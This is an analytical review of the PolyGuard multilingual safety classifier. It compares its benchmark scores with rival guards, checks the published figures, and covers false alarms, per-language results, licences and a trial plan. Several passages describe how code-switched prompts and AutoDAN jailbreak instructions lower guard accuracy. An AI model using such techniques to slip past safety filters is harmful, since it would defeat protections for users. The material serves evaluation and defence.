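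Judging by Yang and colleagues' earlier results, the PolyGuard team seems to have mostly run the rival guards properly. Llama Guard 3's scores are nearly the same in both papers: 78.21 and 78.73 on OpenAI's English moderation data, and 49.40 and 48.51 on English RTP-LX. MD-Judge, however, scored higher on English RTP-LX in the earlier test (92.13 against 85.28).

A policy that didn't fit the test may still have lowered Llama Guard's scores. The policy is the list of unsafe categories in the model's input, and an operator can change it. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a policy written for RTP-LX, its English score rose from 49.40 to 60.17. PolyGuard's comparison seems to have used the default policy, since its scores are so close to the ones Yang and colleagues got with that policy. A better policy would have narrowed the gap on RTP-LX, but most of it would have remained.

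### Text that mixes languages

People who speak several languages often mix them in one message, and attackers can do so deliberately to confuse a safety filter. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a code-switching dataset called CSRT, whose creators used GPT-4 to combine versions of MultiJail prompts in different languages into single prompts. They also used Yang and colleagues' translated and code-switched versions of the Aegis dataset. These are the F1 scores, with the Llama Guard 3 version of the labels for CSRT:

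| Guard | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.10 | 88.55 | 87.85 | 83.00 | 85.13 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 95.19 | 90.02 | 86.96 | 81.18 | 83.81 |
| PolyGuard-Smol | 94.39 | 84.13 | 84.71 | 72.89 | 80.32 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 90.91 | 81.38 | 83.89 | 75.15 | 80.35 |
| Google | 83.14 | 82.19 | 74.54 | 73.60 | 72.89 |
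| Llama Guard 3 | 79.66 | 79.83 | 67.39 | 62.15 | 66.86 |

The two larger PolyGuard models beat all three competing guards in every column. They lose 5 to 6 points when CSRT prompts mix languages, and Smol loses 10. Llama Guard 3 stays level, but at a lower score. On Aegis, PolyGuard does better on mixed text than on fully translated text, perhaps because the mixed text keeps some English.

A typing error seems to explain why DuoGuard appears to be an exception, with a printed score of 89.26 on mixed CSRT prompts, above PolyGuard-Qwen's. CSRT's English prompts are the same as MultiJail's, and DuoGuard's two MultiJail scores in English are 89.18 and 89.26. The code-switching table gives 89.18 and 52.82 for English, then 89.26 and 52.28 for mixed text, so the second and third numbers are probably swapped. DuoGuard's real score on mixed text would then be about 53.

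The Aegis results are the strongest evidence for PolyGuard in the paper. The dataset has its own annotations, so GPT-4o's labels don't bias them. PolyGuard-Qwen beat Aegis-Defensive by 4 points in English and nearly 8 in translation, even though Aegis-Defensive was trained on Aegis data. The translations, by Yang and colleagues, include Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, which are not among PolyGuard's 17 languages.

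These tests don't show how PolyGuard handles attacks designed to defeat a guard. Yang and colleagues also used AutoDAN, a program that generates jailbreak instructions, to attack guards in several languages. MD-Judge scored 99.57 when the malicious instructions added to non-English prompts were in English, but 13.17 against multilingual AutoDAN instructions. Aegis-Defensive's score fell from 100 to 72.65. The PolyGuard paper reports no comparable test.

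### Results on the Patronus tests

Patronus AI picked eight public datasets to show how many unsafe texts Llama Guard 3 missed. Kumar and colleagues ran PolyGuard and other guards on these datasets and measured recall on the unsafe items, so false alarms don't lower the scores.

The published averages are 81.27 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 77.98 for Aegis-Defensive, but the first covers eight datasets and the second only six. Aegis-Defensive has no score on ToxicChat or BeaverTails, presumably because it accepts a single text as input and those datasets pair requests with replies. PolyGuard-Qwen did very well on both (97.65 and 90.65), which raised its average. On the six datasets that both guards took, the results are:

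| Dataset | PolyGuard-Qwen | Aegis-Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, English | 85.32 | 80.32 |
| Jigsaw comments | 83.47 | 79.27 |
| Ukrainian toxicity | 65.24 | 62.80 |
| Thai toxic tweets | 46.47 | 67.29 |
| Toxic text, Portuguese | 84.26 | 86.54 |
| Salad-Data | 97.08 | 91.64 |
| Sum | 461.84 | 467.86 |
| Average (sum / 6) | 76.97 | 77.98 |

Aegis-Defensive is therefore ahead by 1 point. Without the Thai tweets, PolyGuard-Qwen would lead by 3 points. But Thai is one of PolyGuard's languages, and missing more than half of the toxic tweets is a poor result. Aegis-Defensive's recall may be higher partly because it tends to flag too much, as Yang and colleagues observed in low-resource languages.

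PolyGuard works much better on conversations with chatbots than on ordinary online comments, as its training data would suggest. On the five datasets of toxic comments and similar text, PolyGuard-Qwen's average recall is 73.0, compared with 83.8 for Google. On the three datasets about chatbots (ToxicChat, BeaverTails and Salad-Data), PolyGuard-Qwen averages 95.1, MD-Judge 80.5 and Google 58.0.

Outside ToxicChat, the Google figures are probably based on samples of 500, which would give a recall near 50% a margin of error of about 4 points, too little to change the pattern. Kumar and colleagues wrote that they used all samples rather than the subsets of 500 in Patronus AI's original study. However, all 19 scores for the commercial services outside ToxicChat are exact multiples of 0.2%, which is what a sample of 500 would produce.

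### The 5.5% claim

The paper's abstract states that PolyGuard outperforms existing open-weight and commercial classifiers by 5.5%. Kumar and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at this number, and no single comparison in the paper gives it. Here are PolyGuard-Qwen's leads over the rival with the best average in each test:

| Test | Best rival | PolyGuard-Qwen | Rival | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
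| PolyGuardPrompts, requests | Llama Guard 3 | 87.12 | 67.98 | 19.1 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, replies | Llama Guard 3 | 74.08 | 65.74 | 8.3 |
| Multilingual suite | Aegis-Defensive | 74.88 | 70.54 | 4.3 |
| Code-switching tests | Aegis-Defensive | 88.61 | 83.40 | 5.2 |
| Patronus, as published | Aegis-Defensive | 81.27 | 77.98 | 3.3 |
| Patronus, six shared datasets | Aegis-Defensive | 76.97 | 77.98 | −1.0 |

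One way to get 5.5% is to express the leads on the multilingual suite, the code-switching tests and the published Patronus average as percentages of Aegis-Defensive's scores, then average them. The three leads are 6.2%, 6.2% and 4.2%. If the team used this method, the 5.5% includes the unequal Patronus comparison. Restricting that comparison to the six shared datasets would reduce the mean to 3.7%.

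The best-supported finding is that PolyGuard outperforms the open guards of its time on requests to chatbots, since it does so on the Aegis data as well as on PolyGuardPrompts, the paper's own benchmark. The size of the advantage is less certain, and a single percentage doesn't show how much it varies. Llama Guard 3 was better on OpenAI's moderation data, and Google's service caught more toxic comments. The evidence on chatbot replies is weaker because it comes mainly from PolyGuardPrompts. The paper gives no scores for individual languages, so a developer who needs a guard for Czech or Korean can't tell from it how well PolyGuard works in that language.

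The comparison omits WildGuard, an English guard trained on WildGuardMix and the only other guard that could have competed with PolyGuard on refusals. The team could also have trained a Qwen model on just the English part of PolyGuardMix for comparison. Without either, it's hard to say how much of PolyGuard's lead comes from training in 17 languages and how much from WildGuardMix's examples or a newer base model.

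## Deciding whether to use PolyGuard in 2026

For screening requests in its 17 languages, PolyGuard-Qwen is still competitive with guards released a year or more later. Newer guards are better at judging replies, and PolyGuard's false alarms depend heavily on what people send to the chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from companies comparing PolyGuard with their own guards, so they had no reason to overstate its performance.

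### Detecting harmful requests

PolyGuard-Qwen had the highest F1 score on the requests in PolyGuardPrompts in two tests from 2026. In July, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presented a 3-billion-parameter guard that takes its safety rule as a written question. *HaloGuard 2.0* reproduces the Shieldstral team's scores. In November, *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described an Alibaba guard that reads a chatbot's internal activations instead of running as a separate model. The comparisons also include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

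| Guard | PGuard's test | Shieldstral's test |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 86.5 (strict mode) | 84.3 (average of two modes) |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 85.7 | – |
| Shieldstral-3B | – | 84.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | – | 83.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 72.6 | 73.0 |

The lead is too small to matter much. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on another new guard, gives YuFeng-XGuard 88.2 on the same benchmark, 2.5 points higher than in PGuard's test. Astroware AI's larger HaloGuard 1.0 model scores 88.0 in the company's own test, compared with the 87.1 that Kumar and colleagues published for PolyGuard-Qwen. The benchmark also shares its source with PolyGuard's training data. PolyGuard-Qwen seems level with the best newer guards on this benchmark.

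The choice between Qwen3Guard's two modes can greatly change a comparison. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. To create the middle label, the Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marked a text as controversial when the models labelled it differently. On the toxic prompts of RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scores 87.7 in strict mode in PGuard's test and 52.0 in loose mode in SingGuard's.

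The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0 on seven English request datasets, against 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen. However, the 90.0 uses the better of Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes on each dataset, while an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen.

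PolyGuard also does well on older jailbreaks. In PGuard's test, it scores 99.5 on StrongREJECT and 85.7 on the jailbreak part of S-Eval, where Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scores 85.8 and YuFeng-XGuard 94.4. These are fixed lists of prompts, so the scores don't measure what happens when an attacker keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

Dangerous technical questions are harder to catch. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. PolyGuard-Qwen scores 62.3 on its chemistry questions, 24.0 on cybersecurity and 12.4 on biology. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B does worse on all three (46.3, 15.6 and 8.5). The questions often read like an exam paper, with nothing in the wording to suggest bad intent. A chatbot for laboratory scientists would need other protection.

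PolyGuard is also a poor choice for an operator with unusual rules. Calvi and colleagues built a test in which a guard must determine whether a text breaks one specific rule, and half of the texts break a related rule instead. For example, a text about kidnapping should not count as physical assault. On cybercrime, PolyGuard-Qwen scores 0.0 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores 98.0. PolyGuard can recognize cyberattacks, since it scores 88.8 on one set of attack requests in PGuard's test, but it can't apply a rule that an operator writes because it learned a fixed list of 14 categories.

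### Judging replies

PolyGuard-Qwen trails Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's own benchmark, where its training should help it most. The Qwen team measured 74.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 78.1 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. The Qwen model's mode matters little here, since it averages about 77.8 in either one. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap, with 74.9 for PolyGuard-Qwen, 78.1 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode and 79.3 for YuFeng-XGuard.

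English tests show that PolyGuard-Qwen is weak at judging chatbots' replies to XSTest. This test set contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, much like WildGuard's question about killing a Python process, and 200 similar requests that really are dangerous. On a companion dataset of replies, the Qwen team measured 63.4 for PolyGuard-Qwen, while every other guard in the comparison scored at least 83.0. On a Chinese translation, PolyGuard-Qwen scored 54.2.

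The cause seems to be false alarms. In PGuard's test, PolyGuard-Qwen flagged 21.75% of the safe XSTest replies, compared with 1.81% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, the usual set has 446 replies, of which 17.5% are unsafe, which works out to about 78 unsafe replies and 368 safe ones. A guard that caught all 78 and flagged 21.75% of the safe ones would raise 80 false alarms and have an F1 of 66, close to the Qwen team's figure. PGuard reports a much lower F1 of 34.9, perhaps because its version of the dataset has a smaller share of unsafe replies.

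PolyGuard may be flagging some safe replies because the requests before them were dangerous. It flags only 3.82% of XSTest's harmless requests and 1.01% of safe replies on OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. So many of the false alarms on XSTest replies are probably refusals or other safe answers to XSTest's 200 dangerous requests.

Astroware AI found this habit in an early version of its English guard. Its team wrote pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It never flagged only the safe reply, a mistake it would sometimes make if its verdicts depended on the replies. The team then trained the guard further on such pairs and averaged the new weights with the old ones, and its XSTest score rose from 68.0 to 85.4. The same remedy might work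 for PolyGuard.

An operator can look for replies that PolyGuard labels as both harmful and a refusal. Many of these will be false alarms, but some replies refuse in the first sentence and then give harmful instructions anyway, so it would be unwise to pass them all automatically.

PolyGuard does respectably on replies outside XSTest. Its average across the eight English datasets in PGuard's comparison is 76.9, the lowest of the separate guard models, but it rises to 82.9 without XSTest. That is above WildGuard (80.2) and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard (82.1), but below Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (87.1). On the Qwen team's test of the reasoning that some chatbots write before answering, PolyGuard scores 81.1, compared with 84.0 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and at most 77.9 for the other older guards.

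PolyGuard can only judge a complete reply. Most chatbots show their answers word by word, so the operator must either hold back the text until PolyGuard has checked it or accept that users may see harmful content. Qwen3Guard-Stream, HaloGuard 2.0 and PGuard all score a reply while the chatbot is writing it. When PGuard's sequence-based versions detect an unsafe reply, they flag it within the first tenth of the text 86.3% of the time. By Lin and colleagues' estimate, running a second large model as a guard can also raise the cost of serving a chatbot to 2.7 times what it would be without one.

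### False alarms on harmless text

Published false positive rates for PolyGuard range from about 0.5% to 73%. Mozilla.ai's documentation gives both a very low and a very high figure.

| Harmless text | Source of the test | Requests flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | PGuard | 0.55% | 1.15% |
| XSTest | PGuard | 3.82% | 21.75% |
| OR-Bench | PGuard | 8.72% | 1.01% |
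| WildChat, real conversations | PGuard | 14.98% | 10.42% |
| XSTest | Mozilla.ai | 1.6% | – |
| OR-Bench | Mozilla.ai | 73.3% | – |

Lin and colleagues tested PolyGuard-Qwen. In its results, Mozilla.ai doesn't name the model or give the number of items, though its software uses PolyGuard-Ministral by default. Four false alarms on XSTest's 250 harmless requests would give exactly the reported 1.6%, so Mozilla.ai may have used all 250. The OR-Bench figure, printed as 0.733333, equals 11 out of 15, so the sample size was probably a multiple of 15 and may have been small.

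Both of Mozilla.ai's figures can be right because the datasets contain different kinds of harmless request. Requests in XSTest often contain a frightening word whose innocent meaning is obvious from the sentence, and PolyGuard's training data include many similar harmless requests. OR-Bench's machine-written requests come much closer to a forbidden subject, and a reasonable person might hesitate over some of them.

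That doesn't explain why PGuard's figure for OR-Bench is only 8.72%. The most likely reason is the choice of items. OR-Bench is available as a collection of about 80,000 requests and as a subset of about 1,000 that several leading chatbots refused. A guard would flag a far larger share of the subset. The model may also differ. Mozilla.ai's score of 96.6 on WildGuardMix, against 88.1 in the Qwen team's test, is another sign of an unusual sample. Neither OR-Bench figure is a reliable estimate for ordinary traffic.

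WildChat looks like the closest match to a public chatbot's traffic, and PolyGuard-Qwen flags more of it than any other guard in PGuard's comparison. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flags 13.02% of the requests and WildGuard 5.47%. But WildChat contains a lot of sexual material, and Lin and colleagues don't explain how they removed harmful conversations from it, so some of the flags may be correct under PolyGuard's categories, which include erotica. PolyGuard's flag rate on replies is more worrying, at 10.42% compared with 3.94% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

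### Results by language

Kumar and colleagues did not publish scores for individual languages, but the Qwen team did. The table gives F1 scores on the toxic prompts in RTP-LX and the replies in PolyGuardPrompts, with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B run in strict mode.

| Language | Prompts, PolyGuard-Qwen | Prompts, Qwen3Guard | Replies, PolyGuard-Qwen | Replies, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.2 | 92.1 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
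| Arabic | 84.9 | 88.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Chinese | 89.1 | 90.6 | 70.4 | 76.6 |
| French | 89.4 | 90.8 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| Italian | 89.3 | 88.0 | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| Japanese | 90.2 | 91.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| Korean | 86.9 | 86.2 | 73.6 | 77.8 |
| Russian | 91.3 | 91.9 | 70.4 | 78.2 |
| Spanish | 89.0 | 88.9 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Indonesian | 74.6 | 75.3 | – | – |
| Other languages | 78.6 | 83.9 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

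On toxic prompts, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score almost the same in the nine named languages that PolyGuard supports, averaging 89.0 and 89.8 respectively. Qwen3Guard's advantage comes mostly from the last row, which covers 30 other languages, many of which PolyGuard doesn't support. On replies, PolyGuard's scores vary more. It matches Qwen3Guard in Arabic but trails by about 6 points in Chinese and 8 in Russian.

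*Shieldstral* supports the result for requests, though it combines RTP-LX and PolyGuardPrompts into one score per language, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. PolyGuard-Qwen ranks first among ten guards in Arabic, French, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. In Indonesian, which isn't one of PolyGuard's 17 languages, it scores 74.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores 78.5. An operator whose users write in languages outside the 17 should probably start with a different guard.

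Hindi deserves a separate check. Astroware AI trained a small multilingual guard on PolyGuardMix that scores 64.2 on Hindi replies, against 87.1 on English ones, and misses 22.2% of harmful Hindi replies. PolyGuard-Qwen doesn't appear to be nearly as weak in Hindi, which is one of the eight languages in the last row of the table, where PolyGuard averages 74.9 on replies. If its Hindi score were also 64.2, the other seven would have to average 76.4. That is possible but unlikely, because English and Arabic are the only named languages where PolyGuard scores that high. Astroware AI's model may be weaker in Hindi because it is much smaller, with 0.8 billion parameters.

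These replies are mostly translations, so even a good score is weak evidence of performance on local slang or insults. PolyGuard-Qwen's poor recall on toxic Thai tweets is a reason for caution.

### Training a new guard on PolyGuardMix

A team that wants a smaller or faster guard could train one on PolyGuardMix. Astroware AI did so with the 1.06 million training examples that include a reply, and the main training run took 6.9 hours on two Nvidia H100 graphics cards. The data suit this purpose well because they contain about 660,000 different requests, many with several replies, and nearly all the replies are distinct.

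The resulting guard scored 64.9 on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts, just under PolyGuard-Smol's 66.8, and missed 31.7% of the unsafe replies. Astroware AI then collected the guard's mistakes on the benchmark, generated new training examples from them, trained the guard on those examples and averaged the old and new weights. The score rose to 83.1, and the share of unsafe replies missed fell to 7.5%.

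The second score is not a fair estimate of how the guard would do on unfamiliar conversations, because the corrective examples target the same mistakes that the test then measures again. This is a problem even though PolyGuardMix shares no request-and-reply pair with the benchmark. Some of the improvement is probably real, since learning to judge a reply separately from its request should help anywhere. To measure it, the team could have collected mistakes from half of the 1,709 English conversations and their translations, then tested the guard on the other half, keeping all 17 versions of each conversation in the same half.

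Another limit, for anyone building a guard that works word by word, is that PolyGuardMix labels each reply as a whole and doesn't mark where the harm begins. Astroware AI therefore had to treat every unsafe reply in it as unsafe from the first word, even if the reply opened with a harmless introduction.

### Licences

Mozilla.ai lists PolyGuard-Qwen and PolyGuard-Smol under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. It lists PolyGuard-Ministral under the Mistral Research License ("mrl"), so a company would need a separate agreement with Mistral to use that model commercially. Mozilla.ai's library loads the Ministral version by default, so a company that keeps the default settings could end up using a model not licensed for commercial use.

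GPT-4o supplied many of the labels in PolyGuardMix, the training data, and OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models. A company that plans to train a guard on this data and sell it should first get legal advice and check the terms of the original conversation collections.

### Trying PolyGuard on real traffic

Operators will learn more from a trial on their own messages than from any of these benchmarks. PolyGuard-Qwen is the natural version to start with, given its licence and scores.

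1. Write down what counts as harmful for this chatbot, with examples. Decide in particular about medical and legal advice and erotica, which PolyGuard's categories cover.
2. Draw a random sample of about 1,000 exchanges in each language. Harmful messages will be rare in it, so collect about 200 more from user reports and past incidents, or ask native speakers to write some.
3. Have two native speakers label the requests and replies separately, without seeing the guard's answers, and settle their disagreements.
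4. Run PolyGuard without letting it block anything. Run at least one newer guard on the same messages, and test Qwen3Guard in both modes.
5. For each language, work out recall from the harmful messages and the false positive rate from the harmless ones. Keep requests and replies apart, and read the false alarms.

With 1,000 harmless messages, a measured false positive rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 200 harmful messages, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of about 4 points. These samples are large enough to reject a bad guard but too small to distinguish between two similar ones.

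Whether automatic blocking is practical usually depends on the false positive rate. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 0.5% are harmful, and the guard catches 90% of those, or 450 out of 500. The number of false alarms among the 99,500 harmless requests varies with the type of traffic. The first and last rows use roughly the rates that Lin and colleagues measured on Alpaca and WildChat, and the middle row uses an assumed rate.

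| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 547 | 45% |
| 2% | 1,990 | 18% |
| 15% | 14,925 | 3% |

Even at the lowest rate, more than half of the blocked users would have done nothing wrong. An operator in this position could block only the most serious categories and send other flagged messages to a second, slower check. Raising the threshold for a flag is harder, because PolyGuard outputs yes or no and Mozilla.ai's library returns no score. A developer who runs the model directly can read the probability of "yes" and use the trial data to choose a cutoff.
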